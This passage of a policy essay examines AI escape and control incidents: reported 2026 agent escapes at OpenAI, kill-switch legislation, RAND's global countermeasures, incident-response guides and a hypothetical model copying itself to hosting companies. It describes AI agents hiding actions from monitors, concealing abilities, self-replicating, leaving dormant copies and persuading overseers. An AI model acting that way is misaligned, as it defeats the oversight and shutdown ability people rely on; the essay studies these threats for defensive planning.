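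Outsiders had checked only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several more weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this when they published on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

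### What the companies have promised

Early safety policies from AI developers set conditions for halting development if safeguards fell short, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The details of such a condition determine how early it would stop a self-improving AI.

OpenAI's framework also has a Critical level for self-improvement, with the same duty to halt. A model reaches it either by becoming a superhuman research scientist or by speeding up research so much that, for several months running, each new generation takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. OpenAI gives the example of a generation every four weeks.

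If OpenAI relied on the measure of speed, it would stop late, because after three months at that pace it would already have built three new generations of models. METR's estimate for Anthropic, roughly a doubling, is also far below a factor of five. To stop early, OpenAI would therefore have to recognise a superhuman research scientist when it had one, and a model that hid its abilities could prevent that.

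The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that lowering them did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do useful safety research. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft of the policy, told *Time* magazine he feared that danger would rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

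The small model of stopping now or waiting gives Anthropic's argument some support, since the threshold for stopping at once rose about fivefold when a rival would probably cause the same loss anyway. That is a reason to demand more evidence before pausing, but a company with enough evidence should still pause. Both companies had voluntarily paused some work by the end of August, so the newsletter *Transformer* was premature in titling its coverage of the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

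In September OpenAI called for developers to make safety cases before frontier training continues. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. A developer that needs one has to stop until it can argue convincingly that continuing is safe, whereas under a threshold rule it may continue until tests reveal a danger.

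The difference is greatest when tests reveal little, as when an AI may be hiding its abilities. Clean results are then enough to keep the AI below a threshold, but they would make a poor safety case. Somebody still has to judge the safety case, and a company that judges its own has a strong interest in accepting it. OpenAI also promised that month to "slow or stop" work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, but the company itself would decide whether its safeguards were sufficient.

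### Would catching an AI be enough?

In *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024), Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, was pessimistic that it would. He imagined a company whose AIs do nearly all of its research. One of them, assigned ordinary machine-learning work, tries to hack its data centre and copy itself out. Worried staff want to stop using the model until someone can make a strong case that it won't try again.

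Shlegeris feared that the company would refuse. Its leaders would argue that this was one strange case, that AIs often do things nobody can explain, and that engineers had since trained the behaviour away and added monitoring. They would add that stopping would give a huge advantage to competitors who were about to automate their own research. More attempts might follow, but without a clear explanation people would keep disagreeing about whether the AI was scheming.

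If this is a prediction that developers will carry on after catching an escape, OpenAI's September decision counts against it. One agent had got online and consulted a chatbot. A company could easily have dismissed that as an oddity, but OpenAI stopped all training of its most capable models and abandoned the one responsible. Still, it used its pauses much as Shlegeris expected, adding monitoring, isolation and further training and then restarting within weeks. The repairs it made in August did not prevent the September escape.

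These events are a weak test of his argument, because his imagined company would lose much more by stopping. If AI made research ten times as fast, an 11-day pause would lose as much progress as a 110-day pause at the normal pace. OpenAI's agents also seem to have been trying to raise a test score, so better isolation and retraining were more reasonable remedies than they would be for an AI that was plotting against its makers. Hugging Face also announced publicly that it had been attacked. If the only evidence of an escape attempt were in a company's own logs, the company would face much less pressure to stop.

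### The AI Kill Switch Act

The developer decided for itself in nearly all these cases, but in June 2026 the US government caused one to take its models offline. The Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

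The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would create a more direct power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Companies would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the main terms:

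- The bill covers a system if training it cost more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices, and if an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.
- Companies must report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.
- The department may order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.
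- Companies that break the rules face penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day if they defy an emergency order.

A company that earned $500 million a year from a system would make about $1.4 million a day from it, so the larger penalty would be about 15 times its income from that system. The largest developers could bear it more easily.

The events of July moved faster than the 15-day reporting deadline. OpenAI got its alert on 19 July. If the 15 days had started then, the report would have been due on 3 August, five days after staff shut down the last copy they found. Homeland Security could have learned from the report, but it would have come too late for a shutdown order.

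The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack. It covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses), and the attack began in a test of hacking ability. It also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the activity.

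A lawyer could argue the other side. Axios reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released that model. The agents had arguably left the structured test once they were inside another company's network. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, would write detailed rules on which companies, models and incidents count, and might accept this argument.

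A sensible reason to exclude testing is that companies might test less if they had to report every dangerous behaviour their testers provoked on purpose. But Congress could keep that protection and still cover any test that affects systems outside the company.

The restriction to systems offered to others is a more serious gap for a self-improving AI. If a company used such an AI only for its own research, the AI would have no customers or revenue, and the bill would not cover it however dangerous it became. The revenue test could also exclude new models, because a model that went on sale this year would have no revenue from last year unless regulators treated successive versions as one system. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its policy for complying with existing laws, has a similar focus. It applies to models the company has deployed externally, and to internal use only in some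 cases that involve getting round oversight.

On 26 November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, reported that lawmakers had no clear consensus on which AI proposals to include in a final law. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, but President Trump has objected to anything that could hinder the industry.

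### Other bills and orders

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the switch with the companies. Kennedy tried to speed it through the Senate in September, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House on 24 September. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that, according to Stan, directs officials to work towards a shutdown mechanism for the most advanced models and to test it regularly.

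A change to another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could matter more for self-improving AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is adding disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement to the bill. Depending on the wording, these could cover an AI that a company uses only for its own research. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

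### Objections to a kill switch

Critics say no single switch exists. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centres, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. Large models also run across many data centres designed to keep working when one part fails, and the developer may not control all of those centres.

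This objection is strong for copies outside a company's control, but weaker for a model that runs only on the company's own computers. OpenAI's Control Room shows that a central stop is at least technically feasible there. Lieu and Moran ask only that developers keep the ability to stop their own systems. A developer that had to prove this ability would also have to know where its copies were, and OpenAI did not know this in July.

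Others worry about China. Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, said in October that China would not stop, so a global pause could leave the United States behind. Lieu agreed that slowing development was not an option and said his bill would not dictate how companies build models or prevent them from doing so, according to MeriTalk. Guthrie himself supports requiring a kill switch. Lieu's reply answers the objection because a switch barely slows development while nobody uses it. A shutdown order during a close race would raise the objection again, and officials, like the companies, would feel pressure not to act.

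Harm to users may be the hardest objection to answer. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that a shutdown could disrupt businesses overnight, and June's export controls show how a narrow order can end up cutting off everyone. The sponsors propose a graduated response, in which officials could slow a system before shutting it down. Slowing a system would help in a modest incident, but it would probably not be enough if the system were spreading copies of itself.

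Customers could reduce the harm from a shutdown by keeping alternatives ready, but few seem prepared. The software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down even one of their own active AI agents in real time. As businesses rely on AI for more of their work, each shutdown will do more damage, so officials with the legal power to order one may become less willing to use it.

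## After an escape: emergency options, exercises and response plans

A stop order works quickly only on computers controlled by whoever gives it. Once copies of an AI run on other people's machines, its operator has to find them, prove what they are, and get the machines' owners to act. Heron, the invented model from the opening section, copied itself to rented machines on 2 May. Suppose its operator finds out on 5 May and traces forty copies to three hosting companies, one each in the United States, Germany and Singapore.

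The company can't be sure that it has found every copy of Heron. To a hosting provider, a copy looks like any other paying customer. In May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, held a workshop on AI incident response. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants warned that ordinary monitoring of networks and devices may miss an agent's unauthorised actions, and that isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to several connected services. They wanted responders to revoke the agent's passwords and permissions as well. That works only if the agent still depends on its operator's accounts rather than ones it has opened itself.

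Proving whose AI it is can also take time. Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. Heron's developer has the logs and the model for comparison, but the hosts don't. If a foreign company urgently asks a host in Singapore to delete a customer's files, the host has good reason to suspect fraud.

The developer may also be slow to ask, since asking means admitting what happened. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about a breach, and that one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip that went undetected for 72 days. Its writer helped found a security company that would benefit from more concern about such cases, but delays this long would give copies plenty of time to spread.

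### Three options with global reach

If the slow approach failed, a government might consider something more drastic. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) of the American research organisation RAND examined what the United States could do about an AI that had spread worldwide and was about to cause a catastrophe. He chose three options that might reach the whole globe and that one country could carry out alone at short notice.

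The most extreme option is to detonate nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages computers, telecommunications and power grids on the ground. Nobody knows how much equipment this would disable, because buildings and devices differ in how well they are shielded, and the only realistic test would be an actual detonation. A single detonation produces a strong pulse over a fairly small area. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations, spaced out in time. Copies of the AI on the other nine-tenths could keep running unless the detonations had hit all the important data centres.

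The pulses would also cripple the power and communications that people need to survive and keep fighting. An AI with shielded machines or good backups might recover before people did. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like the start of a nuclear war and might respond with nuclear strikes.

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies of the AI to spread and work together. People would have to disrupt the systems that direct traffic and look up addresses, or physically disconnect equipment in many places. Vermeer expects any attempt to be incomplete because the network has so many alternative routes. A shutdown would also severely disrupt services that societies depend on. A copy that had everything it needed on one machine could keep running offline, while the people hunting it would have trouble communicating.

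The last option is to send other AI systems after the rogue one. Vermeer discusses "digital vermin", which would multiply and use up computing resources that the rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and destroy the rogue AI's copies. Both are speculative. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, points out that a hunter would probably need as much freedom as the AI it was hunting, so people who had just lost control of one AI would have to release another.

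Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing a crisis matters most. Gruetzemacher is slightly more hopeful about shutting down networks, because even a partial shutdown could hinder an AI, though he expects copies to keep spreading. He reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, so their broad agreement does not amount to two independent findings.

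Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, though he thinks they would probably be essential to any response. So his pessimism applies to emergencies where those measures have failed. Using any of his three options against forty copies at three hosting companies would do far more harm than Heron had done.

### An exercise with no good list of what to unplug

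Officials facing a real attack might not know that an AI was behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise on this situation that RAND ran four times, starting in spring 2025. The 50 participants were seven current or former senior US officials, ten other current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and other organisations. They played the members of the National Security Council committee that advises the president in a crisis.

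The exercise took two hours and required no preparation. In the first half, players learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water supplies and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack by themselves. The agents were spreading through systems worldwide and taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

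The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would need China's rapid help to lock down networks. A president can't easily mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

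The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Because they were unsure whether more attacks would follow, they leaned towards more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones.

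In every run, players doubted whether the government could shut down the affected machines on a wide scale, and asked how it could shut down only the riskiest. They didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Some wanted physical off switches built into networked machines. In two runs, players worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights. The worry is reasonable, since attackers might also gain access to the switches.

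Attribution dominated the discussion partly because RAND's briefing withheld the attacker's identity and asked players to decide how to respond without it. The conflict between the possible responses is more informative, because it would arise in any attack that could have come from either China or an AI.

A tabletop exercise can reveal questions that nobody in the room can answer. It can't show how an AI would behave, because the designers decide that, or whether a shutdown would work, because nobody shuts anything down. Players who face no consequences may also be bolder or calmer than real officials. RAND's analysts judged from their notes which issues had mattered most and adjusted the scenario slightly between runs. But the missing list is still a finding, because if a group that includes former senior officials doesn't know what to unplug, a real committee could easily waste its first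 hours finding out.

### Deciding what counts as an emergency

Somebody has to decide that there is an emergency before anyone can use an emergency plan. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They define loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. They want governments and developers to agree on a definition, and developers to write and practise escalation procedures.

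Gruetzemacher uses a narrower definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which covers only cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. He separates an AI that is deliberately working against people from an accident, such as many AI systems competing for electricity or money faster than anyone can follow. An accident calls for something like the automatic halts on a stock exchange, which trip quickly and reset easily. Against an adversary, people should escalate in steps, and keep each step in place until they have verified that it is safe to relax. He sorts the measures into three classes:

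| Class | What the incident justifies | Measures against a hostile AI | Measures after an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No significant limits on critical infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic off switches, checks by people |
| 1 | Significant limits | Shutting down networks or computing clusters, with help from other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
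| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns coordinated across countries |

Class 2 measures could harm billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water, so Gruetzemacher reserves them for cases where humanity is about to lose control of its future.

The classes are less useful for choosing a response than they appear. An incident belongs to Class 1 if it *merits* significant limits on infrastructure, so an official has to know what response it merits before she can classify it. Gruetzemacher offers a separate guide to severity, based on how capable a hostile AI is and how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure. These criteria are more useful, though both would be hard to assess in the first days.

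On 5 May, Heron meets the definition of loss of control that Somani and colleagues use, because oversight has failed to constrain it and the results could be catastrophic. Gruetzemacher's definition also depends on how hard it is to regain control, so Heron would meet it if one host refused to close the accounts for two weeks while the copies spread, but not if all three hosts closed them that afternoon.

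It is also unclear which measures to use. Gruetzemacher's Class 0 covers action up to the level of a single data centre, but Heron has copies at three companies. Class 1 requires significant limits on critical infrastructure, and closing forty accounts would not impose any. Gruetzemacher thinks incidents that affect only two or three data centres are unlikely, and his classes leave a gap where Heron's incident falls.

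By June, when there are more copies than anyone can find, the two definitions give the same result. Class 1 measures would probably be justified, but Gruetzemacher warns that they rely on the AI needing infrastructure the authorities can control. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if an AI has gained control of many resources before anyone notices. Both warnings would apply to Heron.

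The broader definition seems better for raising the alarm. A company that waits for proof that regaining control will be extremely costly misses the short period when doing so would have been much easier. The narrower definition is a better test for measures that would hurt the public, because a potential catastrophe alone is a weak reason to shut down a country's networks.

### The American guide of October 2026

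On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published a guide to incidents that happen while developers train and test AI agents. NIST issued it jointly with CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and with the NSA, the National Security Agency. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the guide calls AI "super intelligence" because a recent executive order told agencies to use that term, so the guide applies to today's agents as well as to superintelligence in the usual sense.

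The guide defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and in doing so compromise the limits or oversight their operator imposed. By this test Heron's escape on 2 May was an incident. Its interest in an unrelated server on 20 April might have counted as a near-miss, which the guide also encourages companies to report. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the ten recommended practices, which fall into five stages:

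- Prepare: give agents only the access they need, restrict ways to copy a model's weights, build fast means of stopping them, and assume that they will often find weaknesses.
- Detect: monitor the model, its software, its machine and the network, keep the agents away from the monitors, and plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits.
- Respond: preserve evidence, automatically stop the affected agents, pause similar ones, and revoke any credentials they obtained.
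- Recover: rebuild from versions known to be clean, and restart only after checking that the monitors, limits and off switches work.
- Report: tell the affected parties and the government, and share information with the public where appropriate.

Some of this advice would have helped OpenAI in July, when its agents got back onto the internet within days of a repair. The guide recommends checking before a restart that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agents did. A replay might not have been enough, because it tests only the old route and the agents found a new one. The guide also recommends having people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them, which is more likely to reveal other routes. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies advise using AI for these attacks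 only where one that strays beyond its target could not harm critical systems.

Another recommendation is that recovery from an incident during training should neither reinforce the behaviour that led to it nor make future misbehaviour harder to detect. Ofria ran into this danger with his digital organisms, and it is hard to avoid.

The guide is voluntary, although the National Law Review article predicts that it will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. It also covers an operator's own machines in much more detail than anyone else's. Heron's developer would learn from it what to stop, preserve and rebuild, and to send the three hosts a timeline and transcripts. But the guide is not written for the hosts, who would have to act on that information.

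TechRadar raises the same complaint on behalf of the companies that agents break into. It also objects that the definition excludes actions caused by an outsider's hidden instructions, because the guide counts those actions as instructed. A victim usually can't tell at first whether an agent was following hidden instructions, and needs to respond either way.

On 2 November NIST published its report on the May workshop, and it plans to revise its main incident-response manual. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that a new part may cover AI systems that cause harm through misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. Workshop participants warned that an agent's failure may unfold faster than people can respond. If so, a better manual would help mainly by telling companies what to automate.

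### Who would be in charge

The operator is in charge of its own systems, and the American guide is based on that assumption. Companies must by law report some cybersecurity incidents to CISA, but reporting control incidents as such to NIST and the NSA is voluntary. The shutdown powers Congress is considering would apply to developers and their own systems, so they would do little about copies on someone else's server.

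Responsibility is less clear when a second company is involved. Participants at NIST's workshop recommended stronger contracts that specify what vendors must do and whom they must notify, which suggests that existing contracts don't settle this. In Heron's case, the hosts have a contract with Heron, under whatever name it gave, but none with the developer.

American officials could pressure the host in the United States, but they would have to ask Germany and Singapore to deal with the other two. If either government refused or was slow, the United States could wait while the copies spread, or interfere with computers on an ally's territory. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that an international response would need either coordination or violations of sovereignty, but leaves the geopolitics aside. Vermeer considers coordination too slow and so picks options the United States could carry out alone,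 but concludes that acting alone at short notice would be risky and probably not enough.

If a country's AI escaped, its government would also have to convince other governments that nobody had instructed the AI to act. A government that had used its AI for a deliberate attack would claim the same thing. The evidence to distinguish the two cases would mainly be in the developer's logs, which a rival government could not see or easily trust. Governments could agree in advance on what evidence they would exchange and who would examine it. Otherwise they would have to negotiate this during the crisis.

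Each government can give orders within its own borders, and the operator is expected to warn the people its AI has harmed. But countries have no agreed procedure for deciding that an escaped AI is an international emergency, or for choosing who then directs the response.

### What has to be ready beforehand

Almost every useful measure requires people to prepare before an escape. The right-hand column of the table is a judgement about how well each measure would work if the AI kept getting more capable during the response.

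| Measure | What has to exist beforehand | Against an AI that keeps improving |
|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts at hosting companies | Known contacts and an agreed way to prove a request is genuine | Works while copies are few and recognisable |
| Revoking passwords and permissions | A complete record of what each agent can use | Fails once copies have their own accounts |
| Shutting down computing clusters | Legal authority and controls that people can work by hand | Still works on clusters people can reach, and denies the AI power to train |
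| Partly shutting down networks | Backup communications and a list of services to protect | Slows the spread but leaves running copies alone |
| Sending a hunter AI | A tested hunter that people can control | Gets weaker as the target overtakes it |
| Replacing infected equipment | Spare hardware, and supplies for a long disruption | Doesn't depend on outwitting the AI, but is very slow |

Some of the preparation takes little effort. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes "stand-down drills", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they are inactive and have lost their access. It recommends testing agents in teams, since they may do things together that they would not do alone, and giving them no access to real systems until they pass. Such a drill would have been a good way to discover the fault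 in the automatic stop that failed at OpenAI in September. It is less informative about an AI that might obey in a drill and resist later, unless the software around the AI removes its access whether or not it complies.

Other preparations aim to make drastic measures bearable. Gruetzemacher gives priority to food supplies, medicines and backup power, because leaders who know the public can survive a shutdown are more likely to order one in time. He considers these preparations politically easier than slowing AI development. They would also help in floods and ordinary cyberattacks. But leaders who find a shutdown easier to order may also order one on a false alarm.

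### Whether a response could keep up

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Heron's copies double every two days and that responders remove half of all remaining copies each day. Forty copies would fall to about one in ten days. If Heron became better at hiding and the responders could remove only a quarter each day, the forty would grow to about 72 in the same time. At this doubling rate, the responders have to remove more than 29% a day to reduce the number of copies. A modest improvement in the AI could therefore make a successful response fail, even if the responders worked just as hard.

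An escaped AI might not improve itself much, because training takes a lot of computing power. Each of the small models in Tice and colleagues' experiment took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. If each of Heron's forty copies had one such chip and did nothing else, together they would need three weeks to train one model of that size, and that model would be far weaker than Heron. The copies could improve more quickly by writing better tools for themselves, but this probably would not let them redesign themselves again and again in the way Good imagined.

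The greater danger is the work still going on at the developer, which has far more chips. If Heron is still doing research there, or if its successor is already in training, the escaped copies may soon have the help of a much more capable model. The developer should therefore first stop the research on its own machines, and any model that Heron helped to build. This step also needs no foreign government's permission. In July, OpenAI did not stop all use of its escaped research model and the models derived from it until six days after the alert.

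Reducing the AI to about one copy would not end the incident, because one copy is enough to start it again. A forgotten copy caused the trouble in *True Names*, and Gruetzemacher expects a hostile AI to leave dormant copies, perhaps in pieces on ordinary people's devices, so it can revive itself once people relax their controls. He therefore treats removing the threat as a separate step that must come before networks return to normal. The only nearly certain method he offers is to keep the controls indefinitely or replace the equipment, which few governments would do once the AI seemed to be gone.

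Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, argue for defences that don't depend on matching the AI's abilities, because even a superintelligence would have to obey the laws of physics and the limits of computation. If a power station accepts a command only when somebody turns a physical key, or a robot accepts only orders with a valid cryptographic signature, greater intelligence doesn't help an AI bypass the key or forge the signature. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum post responding to their work, notes that this puts the box around the things an AI might attack instead of around the AI. Such defences would also protect against a criminal or a hostile government that had an obedient AI.

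These defences have to be in place before the escape and cover nearly everything that matters, since an AI can look for whatever the engineers missed. According to Gruetzemacher, the aim is to leave a superintelligence with only methods that carry a real risk of failure or detection, such as persuading people. That would be a large improvement over an open network. But AI systems already persuade people better than champion debaters, so whoever holds the key would be in much the same position as the gatekeeper of an AI box.
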